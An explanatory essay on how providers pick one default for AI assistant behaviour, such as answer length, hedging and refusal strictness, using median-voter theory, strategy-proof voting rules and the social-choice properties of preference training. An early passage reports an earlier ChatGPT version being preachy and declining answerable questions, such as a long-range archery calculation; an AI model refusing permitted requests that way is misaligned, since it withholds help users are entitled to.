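# Choosing one shared default for an AI model when users want different settings

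## Shared defaults and preferences along one scale

A shared default is the way an AI model behaves towards every user who has not asked for something else. People who type a question into a chatbot often don't say how long the answer should be, how many caveats it should include, or how cautious the model should be with a request that might conceivably do harm. The model has to settle these things without being told, even though users want different things. For example, the company that runs the model has to serve users who want two lines and users who want two pages before it can tell them apart.

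A dial is one feature of a model's behaviour that someone can turn up or down, such as answer length, hedging or refusal strictness. Hedging is how heavily the model qualifies its statements, and refusal strictness is how readily it declines a request because the answer might help someone do harm. A setting is a value on a dial, and it describes a tendency more than a fixed quantity. For example, a model with a low setting for length still writes more about a business plan than about tomorrow's weather.

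OpenAI changed all three settings in ChatGPT during 2026. In March it updated the most-used model after complaints that the previous version was preachy and refused questions it could have answered safely. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) compares how the two versions respond to a user who asks for help with trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery. The old version first declines to help anyone hit a real target at long range, then lists safer things it could do, and finally asks whether the request is for a game, a story, a physics lesson or real archery. The new version agrees to help and asks for the draw weight, the arrow's mass and the distance. The change also applied to users who had been happy with the extra caution.

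In May, OpenAI then introduced a more concise default model for all ChatGPT users (*GPT‑5.5 Instant*, 2026). It uses about 30% fewer words, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT’s New Default Model*. Such changes reach many people at once, since 1 billion people a week were using ChatGPT by August, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe an October rollout in which everyone on the free and Go plans chats with the same model, GPT-6 Luna. Even subtle changes to a chatbot's tone can set off a backlash, as Axios observed in *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

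### Where defaults come from

A model has defaults whether or not anyone picks them. Models learn their habits from training data, as OpenAI pointed out in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), and programmers don't write code that sets how much a model hedges. A developer who never considers hedging therefore still ships a model that hedges at some rate.

Developers write down some defaults. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), its public document on how its models should behave, gives the example of a request for code where it is unclear whether the model should explain the code in detail or just provide something that runs. OpenAI writes down an answer because it considers working one out from general principles every time impractical and thinks doing so makes the model's behaviour less predictable. The company accepts that such defaults "will not work for all users and contexts".

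OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) defines defaults as "overridable starting points", the assistant's "best guess" at how to behave when neither the user nor the developer building on the model has specified a preference. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) similarly describes the default behaviours of the company's model, Claude, as "how it behaves absent other instructions". Both companies limit which defaults users may change and how.

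A model's actual defaults can differ from its documented ones. When OpenAI tested six of its models against the Model Spec, compliance with the whole document, including hard rules as well as defaults, ranged from 72% for GPT-4o, the oldest of them, to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Training sometimes teaches a model things nobody intended, and companies also make simpler mistakes. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time one of its models spends thinking before it answers, because users seemed to prefer faster replies. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the change also accidentally lowered the "Extended" level, which people select when they want more thinking. OpenAI restored it on 4 February, more than three weeks later.

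### Preference training and the typical user

Much of a model's default behaviour comes out of preference training, which means tuning a model on people's comparisons or ratings of its answers. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the standard version, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) set it out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score, so that the scores account for people's choices as well as possible. The usual assumption is that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

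$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here $r$ is the score. When two answers have equal scores, people are equally likely to pick either one. They pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and about 88% of the time when it is 2. Finally, the developer tunes the original model towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original.

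If the people comparing answers tend to pick the longer one, longer answers score higher and the tuned model writes more, even though nobody has set a number for answer length. The model can also end up writing more than people want. Liu and colleagues list overly verbose answers among the things that can score well with a reward model but badly with people.

The $r$ in the formula does not depend on who is choosing. The standard model therefore assumes that everyone giving feedback shares the same underlying preferences, as Liu and colleagues point out. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes the classical approach the same way. The result is a pooled model, which learns from everyone's feedback together with no information about who gave it. If one person likes short answers and another likes long ones, the formula treats their disagreement as noise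 around the taste of one typical user.

This typical user is a weighted average of the people who gave feedback, and people with firm views count for less than they would in a straight average. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) derives the weights, assuming the data follow a normal distribution. On any one pair of answers, the weight on a person's tastes is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the person picks the first answer. For someone equally likely to pick a short answer or a long one, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25. For someone who picks the short one 95% of the time, it is a little under 0.05, about a fifth as much.

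The tuning step then favours the majority. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that when people split over two answers, the tuned model follows the population's preferences raised to a high power, such as the 10th or the 100th. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer and 40% a long one, and the model starts out equally likely to write either. The population's odds of 1.5 to 1, raised to the tenth power, become nearly 58 to 1, so the tuned model writes the short answer about 98% of the time. A company that wants one consistent default might accept that, but the calculation is no reason to think the short answer is the right default.

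*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that every way of merging different people's preferences involves value choices. The argument is motivated by the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of fairness conditions, although the theorem's own conditions don't carry over directly to RLHF. The conclusion hardly depends on the theorem, because a procedure that discounts firm opinions and magnifies majorities already embodies a choice about whose preferences count, one the developer may not have noticed making. The paper also notes that a user in the minority on formality, level of detail and style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three.

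### Ideal settings and single peaks

Differences between users are easier to reason about one dial at a time. A user's ideal setting is called their peak. A preference is single-peaked when it has one peak and, on each side of it, the user likes settings less the further away they are. For example, a dial for answer length might run from 0, as short as the model can manage, to 10, exhaustive. Someone with a single-peaked preference and a peak at 4 likes 5 more than 6, 6 more than 9, and 3 more than 1. The definition doesn't determine how they rank 2 against 7, which are on opposite sides of the peak, so two people with a peak at 4 can disagree about that.

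Not every preference is single-peaked. A programmer who asks for code might most want the bare code, at 1, ready to paste in. The second choice might be a full tutorial, at 9, which the programmer could learn from. A half-explained version, at 5, comes last because it is too long to paste and explains too little to learn from. If this preference were single-peaked, the programmer would like 5 more than 9, because 5 is closer to the peak and on the same side of it. A developer who moved the default from 9 to 5 as a compromise would make things worse for this user.

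### Eleven users and one dial

Suppose eleven users share a model, and that their ideal answer lengths on the dial from 0 to 10, in whole steps, are:

1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9, 9, 10

If the eleven users are lined up by ideal setting, the median user is the sixth, who has five users on either side and an ideal of 4. The ideal settings add up to 55, so the mean is 5. The midpoint of the extremes, 1 and 10, is 5.5, which falls between two steps of the dial. Most of these users want fairly short answers, but a smaller group wants very long ones, which pulls the mean above the median. No setting is ideal for more than two users, so any shared default will differ from what at least nine of them would most like.

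OpenAI's phrase "best guess" doesn't pick out a number here. If the best guess is the one that exactly suits the most users, then 2, 3 and 9 tie. If it is the one that comes closest overall, the result depends on how much worse a wide miss is than a near one. There are five main answers to the question of which value to pick:

- Use the median user's setting, which is 4 in this population.
- Use the setting that minimises total loss. A user's loss is how much worse off that user is at a given setting than at the ideal one.
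- Use the setting that works best given who will change it. An override is a user's own change away from the default, by a menu or by an instruction such as "keep it short", and people who make one don't have to live with the default.
- Set the dial by accuracy and harm and not by taste. How much a model should hedge plausibly depends on how often it is wrong, and refusal strictness affects people who are not in the conversation at all.
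- Drop the single value and personalise. Personalisation means giving different users different settings, whether they choose them, as they can with ChatGPT's tone controls, or the system infers them.

Choosing among these depends partly on values and partly on four questions of fact. One is whether each person's preferences about model behaviour have a single peak on one scale. The usual argument for the median assumes they do, and a population with many programmers like the one above would undermine that argument.

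The default would hardly matter if every user could easily change it and did. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* reports that users largely ignored ChatGPT's menu for switching models. That may be a poor guide to what people do when answers are too long, because choosing between models takes some knowledge, unlike typing "shorter".

Personalisation gains little if most users want nearly the same thing, and a model that infers each user's settings can do harm if it infers them badly.

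In the example, the eleven ideal settings are given. A real developer has to estimate them from which answers people pick, how they rate them and whether they come back. These estimates can be wrong, because a person may well give a higher rating to an answer that serves them less well.

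## The case for the median user's setting

In the example, the median user's ideal setting is 4. Two main arguments support making it the default. First, 4 wins a vote against any other setting. Second, if a developer asks users for their ideal settings and adopts the median, no user can get a better result by lying. Both arguments require single-peaked preferences and apply to one dial at a time.

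### The median wins every vote

The economist Duncan Black published the voting result in 1948, in *On the Rationale of Group Decision-making*. He had in mind a committee that votes on options two at a time. Its members may sit in one room or live all over the country, as he wrote in a passage reproduced in the forum post *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948*. Black expected single-peaked preferences to turn up in important practical problems, and Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, gives numerical quantities such as the school-leaving age as an example. Answer length is also a numerical quantity.

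Black's theorem is that when everyone's preferences are single-peaked, the median ideal setting beats every other setting in a majority vote. To prove it for an odd number of users $n$, let $m$ be the median ideal setting and take any setting $a$ below $m$. Every user whose ideal is $m$ or higher prefers $m$ to $a$, because $m$ either is their ideal or lies between $a$ and their ideal. This group includes the median user and everyone above, so it has at least $(n+1)/2$ members, which is a majority. For settings above $m$, the same argument works with the users whose ideal is $m$ or lower. When $n$ is even, there are two middle users, and Vlek notes that the worst possible outcome is a tie between their ideal settings.

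If each of the eleven users prefers whichever setting is nearer to their ideal, 4 beats 5 by six votes to five, with support from the users whose ideals are from 1 to 4. It beats 3 by the same margin, with support from everyone whose ideal is 4 or more. More distant settings do worse. For example, 4 beats 9 by seven to four, because the user whose ideal is 5 also votes for 4. The theorem doesn't require users to prefer the nearer setting. If the user at 5 preferred 9 to 4, which a single-peaked preference allows, 4 would still win by six to five.

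Any move away from 4 therefore makes at least six of the eleven users worse off. The developer can also find 4 without asking users for their ideal settings. Suppose the default is 8, and the developer tests one step at a time and keeps whichever setting the majority prefers. A majority prefers 7 to 8, 6 to 7, 5 to 6 and 4 to 5, so the developer reaches 4 and stops there because a majority prefers 4 to 3.

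This works only if someone puts 4 to the vote. The political scientist Aldrich explains, in an article also titled *Duncan Black*, that the theorem assumes anyone can propose any option at any time. A company that tests its current default against a single alternative doesn't meet that condition. If it compares 2 with 9, then 2 wins by seven to four, and the company never learns that most users would rather have 4.

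Single-peaked preferences also keep majorities consistent. Without them, one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, so every option loses to another. Starr and Kravitz (2009) prove in *Salvaging Majority Rule* that this can't happen when preferences are single-peaked. Arrow's impossibility theorem doesn't apply here, because it concerns rules that must work for every possible set of preferences. This protection covers only one dial, because Black's result doesn't extend to options that differ in more than one dimension, as Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) point out in *Aggregation and Social Choice*.

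Majority support is a good reason to choose a setting, but it isn't conclusive. A six-to-five vote between settings 4 and 5 doesn't measure how much each user cares. Black came to think that a committee should pick the option that stands highest "on average" in its members' preferences. In *Arrow's Work and the Normative Theory of Committees*, Black (1991) accepted more than one procedure because there is more than one kind of average.

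### Why lying doesn't help

If a developer bases the default on the ideal settings users report, some users may be tempted to misreport theirs. A rule for choosing the default is strategy-proof if no user can get a setting they like better by misreporting their ideal, whatever the other users report.

The mean is not strategy-proof. When all eleven users are honest, the mean is 5. The user whose ideal is 7 would like longer answers than that. By reporting 10, this user raises the total from 55 to 58 and the mean to 5.27, which is closer to 7. (This assumes that the dial can stop between whole steps.)

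Other users can exaggerate too, in either direction. Suppose everyone who finds the current result too long reports 0, and everyone who finds it too short reports 10. The reports stop changing when six users report 0 and five report 10, which gives a mean of 50/11, or about 4.55. Nobody can then improve the result for themselves, because everyone is already exaggerating as much as the dial allows. 4.55 isn't a bad default, but a developer who looked at the reports would see two extreme camps and no sign that anybody wanted a 3 or a 5.

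When the default is the median report, the user at 7 gains nothing by reporting 10, because the sixth report in order is still 4. Any report of 4 or more gives the same result, and a report below 4 would lower it to 3, which this user likes even less. The same reasoning applies in reverse to users below the median, and the median user already has their ideal setting. So reporting honestly is at least as good for each user as any lie, and users can see this without knowing what anyone else has reported.

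Groups can't do better by coordinating either, as Vlek notes. If all four users with ideals of 7 or more agree to report 10, the median stays at 4. It rises only if someone whose ideal is 4 or lower reports a number above 4, and that person would end up worse off. A developer who uses the median therefore needn't worry much about people who already want longer answers agreeing to exaggerate.

### Phantom votes

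Some other rules are strategy-proof too, but they are all closely related to the median. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considered rules under which each person reports only an ideal point, and required them to be strategy-proof, anonymous and efficient. A rule is anonymous if the result doesn't depend on who made which report, and efficient if it never picks a setting when everyone would prefer some other one.

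Moulin proved that the rules with all three properties are exactly those that add some fixed ballots to the real ones and take the median of the whole set. Economists call the fixed ballots phantom votes. Nakada and Yoshimura (2026), in *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, state the rule for $n$ users with $n-1$ phantoms:

$$f(p_1, \dots, p_n) = \text{median}\{p_1, \dots, p_n, x_1, \dots, x_{n-1}\}$$

Here $p_1$ to $p_n$ are the users' reports and $x_1$ to $x_{n-1}$ are the phantoms, which the provider fixes before seeing any reports.

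The mean is not on the list because it depends on how far above or below the result each report is. Suppose a rule gives 5, and a user who had reported 7 reports 10 instead. If the result goes up, some user with an ideal of 7 would gain by reporting 10. If it goes down, a user with an ideal of 10 would gain by reporting 7. A strategy-proof rule must therefore give 5 in both cases, so it can depend on whether this user's report is above the result but not on how far above.

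Efficiency limits the number of phantoms. With eleven users and twelve phantoms at 0, the median would be 0 even if every user preferred 1.

A provider can use phantoms to lean one way. Seven phantoms at 0 and three at 10 favour shorter answers. In order, the 21 numbers begin with seven 0s and then 1, 2, 2 and 3, so the eleventh number, the median, is 3. Other splits of the ten phantoms give other settings:

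| Phantoms at 0 | Phantoms at 10 | Resulting setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |

Five phantoms at each end cancel out, so the result is the ordinary median. Moving two from the upper end to the lower end lowers the result by one step, while moving two the other way raises it by three, because no user has an ideal of 6.

The split of seven and three amounts to a supermajority requirement. The default reaches a given setting only if at least eight of the eleven users report that setting or a higher one. Eight users report 3 or more, but only six report 4 or more, so the result is 3. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) connects phantom votes with this sort of description, which specifies the coalitions of voters large enough to win. A provider could publish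 such a rule for refusal strictness, for example by promising to loosen the default only as far as eight users in eleven want, and users would still have no reason to lie about their preferred setting.

The lean loses the provider majority support, since six of the eleven users prefer 4 to 3. In a more extreme version, the provider puts all ten phantoms at 6, and the result is 6 unless every user's report is on the same side of 6. That rule is anonymous, efficient and strategy-proof, but users have almost no influence on the result.

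Moulin concluded that when preferences are single-peaked, it makes little sense to object to the median or its variants. Strategy-proofness is a reason to prefer any of these rules to the mean, but preferring the plain median to its variants requires another argument, such as Black's about majorities.

Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, proves versions of Moulin's theorem for any set of points on a line, so the theorem also applies to a dial with whole steps. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *On strategy-proofness and symmetric single-peakedness*, show that if every user prefers the nearer setting, as in the example, medians with certain jumps are also strategy-proof. The mean is still not strategy-proof under this condition, as the example of the user at 7 shows.

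### Manipulating preference training

Preference training normally works from ratings or comparisons of answers, not from reported ideal settings. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes how a rater could manipulate an average rating. Three people rate an answer from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3 and expects the other two to give it a 6. Honest ratings would average 5. If the first rater gives a 0 instead, the average falls to 4, closer to that rater's true score of 3. The median is 6 in both cases.

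Conitzer and colleagues add the condition that the rater's only goal is to move the final rating closer to their true one. Raters might care more about what the model learns to write. Suppose three people honestly rate a long answer 4, 6 and 8, so its median is 6, while a short answer to the same question has a median of 7. If the person who gave the 6 wants the long answer to win, they can give it a 10 instead, which raises its median to 8. A developer who asks people for their ideal settings avoids this problem, because they are then reporting on the thing they will get.

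In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences under two existing RLHF methods designed for raters with different tastes. The first method maximises a cautious estimate of the raters' overall satisfaction, and the second maximises the satisfaction of the least satisfied rater. In the worst case, a single dishonest rater can make the result of the first method almost arbitrarily bad by claiming to care strongly about a feature of the answers that no rater cares about.

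A company that trains an ordinary pooled model uses neither method, but it is still exposed to misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard RLHF combines preferences in the same way as a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points according to its place in each person's ranking. People can gain by misreporting their preferences under that rule too.

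Preventing manipulation limits how much satisfaction a method can guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, any strategy-proof RLHF method does at least $k$ times worse than the best possible result in the worst case, where $k$ is the number of raters. With eleven raters, no strategy-proof method can guarantee more than one eleventh of the best achievable average satisfaction. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. According to this theorem, when people can have any preferences over three or more options, a strategy-proof rule must either always follow the same person or only ever choose between the same two options.

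Moulin got around that theorem by restricting the preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead restrict what the model can do, by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently of the others. Their method first estimates each rater's preferences separately, so the developer has to know who gave which feedback, which a pooled model doesn't record. It then takes the median of the raters' weights on each feature. Finally, because the estimates are uncertain, it picks the behaviour that does best under the least favourable estimates that fit the data.

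Under this method a rater may still gain a little by lying, but the possible gain shrinks as each rater makes more comparisons. If $k$ raters make $c$ comparisons each and there are $d$ features, the method falls short of the best possible result by at most roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{c}}$$

leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best behaviour. The $k$ in front of the second root is a cost of using the median, and it remains even if all the raters have identical tastes. To double the number of raters without weakening that part of the guarantee, a developer needs four times as many comparisons from each of them, or eight times as many in all.

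The first term gets smaller with more raters because, in the proof, the median of their tastes approaches the mean. That is reasonable if tastes are spread evenly around the mean, but it needn't happen if they are lopsided. For example, a million copies of the eleven users would still have a median of 4 and a mean of 5.

The method also fits the dials in this example badly. It treats each rater's satisfaction as a weighted sum of features. If length is one of the features, a rater must want answers either as long as possible or as short as possible, so nobody can have an ideal of 4. Adding the square of length as a feature would allow an ideal in the middle, but the method requires features that the developer can adjust independently, and length and its square always change together. So the guarantee doesn't yet cover a dial on which people have ideals like 3 or 7.

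In another model, the median itself gives raters a reason to lie. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) studies raters who give feedback repeatedly and each want as much weight as possible in the system's decisions. Under a median, only the rater whose report is the median has any weight. In the example, the user at 7 would have no weight if they reported honestly, and would do better to report 4 for a chance of being the median rater. Hao and Duan prove that raters can all end up reporting the same number, and that it can be any number, regardless of what they prefer.

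This doesn't contradict Moulin's theorem. Moulin's users care about the result, whereas Hao and Duan's raters care about being the person whose report is used, even if that means reporting something they don't believe. That motive would be strange for users, who have to live with the default, but it is more plausible for paid raters if a company retains those who agree with the consensus.

Hao and Duan's own solution is to reduce the weight of raters whose feedback poorly predicts customers' eventual preferences, so that raters do best by being honest. But this mechanism is designed to find the single most accurate rater, so it suits questions with a right answer better than it suits users who want different things.

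### If nobody wants to lie

Raters may have no motive to lie. Someone who presses a thumbs-down button probably doesn't know how the company combines ratings, and one rating among millions makes almost no difference. Conitzer and colleagues accept that raters who know less about other people's preferences may have less incentive to manipulate the result, but warn that developers often can't guarantee this ignorance. The work on manipulation doesn't show how common it is. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove what dishonest raters could do, and Hao and Duan run simulations with randomly generated preferences, but neither team observed real raters lying.

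Strategy-proofness matters much less if everyone is honest, but Black's argument still holds because it has nothing to do with lying. People can also exaggerate without trying to manipulate the result. An annoyed user who says 10 but would be happy with 7 moves the mean as much as someone who exaggerates by the same amount on purpose.

Nakada and Yoshimura argue for the median without assuming anything about whether people lie. They start with someone who knows people's ideal settings but little else about their preferences, as a developer probably would. Their first requirement is that a setting the rule picks never loses a majority vote to one it leaves out, whatever people's preferences among settings other than their ideals. Their second is that changes among the most extreme ideals don't affect the result, as long as the middle of the group stays the same. They prove that the median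 is the only efficient rule that meets both requirements.

The second requirement protects against outliers, but not against every mistake. If the user whose ideal is 1 selects 10 by accident, the median rises from 4 to 5. The mean rises slightly less, from 5 to 5.82. The median changes because the mistake moves the user from below it to above it. With thousands of users, many of them close to the median, the same mistake would barely change the median.

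The median also doesn't depend on how the developer numbers the dial. Suppose that setting 0 means about 10 words and each further step doubles the length, so that 4 means 160 words and 10 means 10,240. The median user wants 160 words, which is still setting 4. The mean of the eleven ideal lengths is about 2,045 words, which lies between settings 7 and 8. A developer who averages words would therefore choose a default more than six times as long as one who averages settings and gets 5. Hedging and refusal strictness lack a natural unit like words, so any average of them depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

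### If the raters are not the users

The case for the median is much weaker when the people who give feedback differ from the people who use the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that their raters represent the population whose preferences matter. In practice, developers have recruited raters through services such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI, as Conitzer and colleagues describe. Even feedback from actual users comes only from those who choose to give it, and they may not represent the rest.

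In the example, suppose the four users with ideals of 7 or more send feedback twice as often as everyone else, and the developer counts each piece of feedback as a separate vote. There are now 15 votes, and the middle one, the eighth, is 7. The median rises from 4 to 7 while the mean rises only from 5 to 6, so the extra votes distort the median more than the mean, even though every user is honest.

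A user could also shift the median on purpose by reporting from several accounts. If the user whose ideal is 7 opens two extra accounts and reports 7 from each, there are 13 reports and the median is 5. Conitzer and colleagues discuss a separate property called false-name-proofness, which means that nobody can benefit from using several accounts. The median doesn't have this property, so a developer who collects feedback online has to limit each person to one report by other means.

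Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing raters the way organisers choose members of a citizens' assembly, so that the group resembles the whole population. The developer could also weight the raters. If each piece of feedback from the four users who send twice as much counts for half, the median returns to 4. A weighted median is still strategy-proof as long as nobody's weight depends on what they report. But because the developer doesn't know the ideal settings of people who never give feedback, it has to base the weights on things it can observe, such as a user's country or type of task. This works only if the users in each group who don't give feedback want roughly the same setting as those who do.

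## The case for counting how much each user loses

A majority vote ignores how much each user cares. A developer who wants to harm users as little as possible would instead estimate how much each user loses under each setting, add up these losses, and pick the setting with the lowest total.

The result depends on how quickly a user's loss grows as the default moves away from their ideal. Statisticians call this relationship a loss function.

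### How loss grows with distance

The simplest loss function is distance itself, so each step away from a user's ideal adds the same loss for every user. The total is then lowest at 4, where it is 29 steps. Moving the default from 4 to 5 brings it one step closer to five users and one step further from six, so the total rises to 30. Moving it down to 3 also gives 30. In any population, moving the default towards the side with more users reduces the total until the default reaches the median. With this loss function, adding up losses therefore gives the same answer as Black's vote.

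Small misses may matter much less than large ones, though. Someone who wants a 4 might not notice a 5 but be very annoyed by a 9. Squaring the distance captures this, because one user five steps away then counts as much as 25 users one step away. The total squared distance from a setting $s$ to the ideals $p_i$ is smallest when $s$ is the mean, where the slope $2\sum_i (s - p_i)$ is zero. In the example, the total is 104 at 5 and 115 at 4.

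A developer could also minimize the largest single loss instead of the total. The best setting is then the midpoint of the extremes, 5.5, which is 4.5 steps from both the user at 1 and the user at 10. A default of 4 is 6 steps from the user at 10.

| Setting | Total distance | Total squared distance | Largest single distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 30 | 148 | 7 |
| 4 | 29 | 115 | 6 |
| 5 | 30 | 104 | 5 |
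| 5.5 | 31.5 | 106.75 | 4.5 |

Settings 4 and 5 both do fairly well under all three loss functions. If a developer is sure that one of these loss functions is about right but doesn't know which, choosing between 4 and 5 isn't worth much effort.

### When one direction is worse

An answer that is too long may cost a user more than one that is too short, or the reverse. Suppose each step too long costs $a$ and each step too short costs $b$. If the developer raises the default by one step from $s$, every user whose ideal is $s$ or lower loses $a$, and everyone else gains $b$. Writing $F(s)$ for the share of users whose ideal is $s$ or lower, the step is worth taking when

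$$b\,(1 - F(s)) > a\,F(s), \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad F(s) < \frac{b}{a+b}$$

The developer should therefore keep raising the default until at least a share $b/(a+b)$ of users have ideals at or below it. This setting is the $b/(a+b)$ quantile, which is the median when $a$ and $b$ are equal. In *Regression Quantiles*, Bassett and Koenker (1978) built a widely used statistical method on the fact that quantiles solve a minimisation problem of this kind. Koenker and Hallock (2001), in *Quantile Regression*, describe the median as the method's central special case.

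If being too long is twice as bad as being too short, then $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and the target share is one third. Three of the eleven users have ideals of 2 or less, which is under a third, and five have ideals of 3 or less, which is over a third, so the best setting is 3. The total loss is 34 at that setting, compared with 36 at 2 and 38 at 4. If being too short is twice as bad as being too long, the best setting is 7.

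The developer needs to know only the ratio of the two losses. The rule is also strategy-proof, because here it always picks the fourth-lowest ideal, which is what seven phantom votes at 0 and three at 10 produce. The phantom votes' lean towards short answers, which looked arbitrary before, now follows from a judgement about users' losses that the developer can defend or revise.

### When the middle suits nobody

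The loss functions so far assume that each further step in the same direction adds at least as much loss as the one before. That is wrong for users who have a limit beyond which an answer is useless. For example, if someone needs text that fits in a short message, a reply three times too long is no worse for that purpose than one twice too long.

Suppose each user accepts only settings within one step of their ideal. The mean, 5, then satisfies two of the eleven users. The median, 4, satisfies four, and either 2 or 3 satisfies five. The median would also lose a vote against 3, because two users accept 3 but not 4, one accepts 4 but not 3, and the rest have no preference between them. Black's theorem doesn't apply, because users who are equally unhappy with every setting outside their range don't have single-peaked preferences. A less extreme assumption also favours short answers. If loss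 grows with the square root of the distance from a user's ideal, so that each step adds less loss than the last, the best setting is 3.

How loss grows with distance matters most when users form two separate groups. Suppose five users want 2 and five want 9. The total distance is 35 at every setting from 2 to 9, because each step towards one group is a step away from the other. If loss is squared distance, the best setting is the midpoint, 5.5. But if users accept only settings within one step of what they want, any setting from 4 to 7 satisfies nobody, while 2 or 9 satisfies half of them.

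Now suppose an eleventh user joins. If this user wants 2, the median is 2, and if they want 9, the median is 9. The mean differs far less between the two cases, at 5.2 and 5.8. A developer who uses the median in such a population could reverse the model's behaviour because of a tiny change in who its users are.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that preference training has the same problem. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, RLHF always gives the answer that the larger of two groups prefers, even if that group is only slightly larger. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) does the same. It skips the reward scores and looks for a way of answering that no other way beats on average.

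Kim and colleagues want the model to give each group's favourite answer at least roughly in proportion to the group's size. With five users at 2 and five at 9, half of the answers would be short and half long. Each user would be 3.5 steps from their ideal on average, the same as with a fixed setting of 5.5. But users who accept only settings within one step of their ideal would get a usable answer half the time instead of never. Nobody could predict how long the next answer would be, though the developer could avoid this problem by giving the two groups separate defaults if it can tell them apart.

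### What preference training minimises

Preference training has a built-in loss function, even though the developer never writes one down. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count here is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

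Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Fitting stops when no change to any answer's score would improve the fit. At that point, each answer's predicted win rate equals its actual one:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \text{average over } z \text{ of } \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(z))}}$$

Here $z$ runs over the alternatives and $r$ is the score. The right-hand side increases with $r(y)$, so answers with higher win rates must have higher scores. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

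Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count is an average of percentiles. A user's loss from an answer is then the share of alternatives they would have preferred, so the result depends on which alternatives are included.

Suppose the eleven users compare answers at settings 1 to 10, all equally common, and always choose the one nearer their ideal, tossing a coin to break ties. Setting 4 wins 62.6% of its comparisons, 3 wins 61.6% and 5 wins 60.6%, so the reward model scores 4, the median, highest. Now suppose the model never writes anything shorter than a 4, so users only see answers from 4 to 10. Setting 5 now wins 62.9% of its comparisons and 4 wins 62.1%. The reward model now scores 5 highest, even though users' preferences are unchanged and six of the eleven prefer 4 to 5.

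More data doesn't help. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) describes a case with unlimited comparisons in which raising one answer's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of two other answers. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which three of five people rank blue first, but red still has the highest Borda count.

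The built-in loss also takes little account of how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for students applying to college, most of whom have high family incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose the information is a nuisance worth 1 point to 80% of users and a benefit worth 20 points to the rest. Including it would produce an average gain of 3.2 points per user, but 80% of comparisons would favour leaving it out, so the model would learn to do that. Siththaranjan and colleagues accept that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

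Training can also settle on a compromise that hardly anyone wants. Shirali and colleagues give an example about the length of summaries, with three equally common types of user:

| Type of user | Short | Medium | Long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium is the worst length on average, but the reward model ranks it first. Medium wins only about 50.3% of its comparisons with either of the others, but the tuning step can turn this small lead into a large one. Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 people on how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase. The four options ran from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The Borda count ranked the third option first, although it was only the second or third choice of each political group.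 The average of the groups' estimated preferences was highest for "not at all likely".

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count does agree with average satisfaction if people's deviations from the average are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same distribution for every answer. Independence is implausible on a dial, because someone who likes a 9 more than most people do probably likes an 8 more than most people do too.

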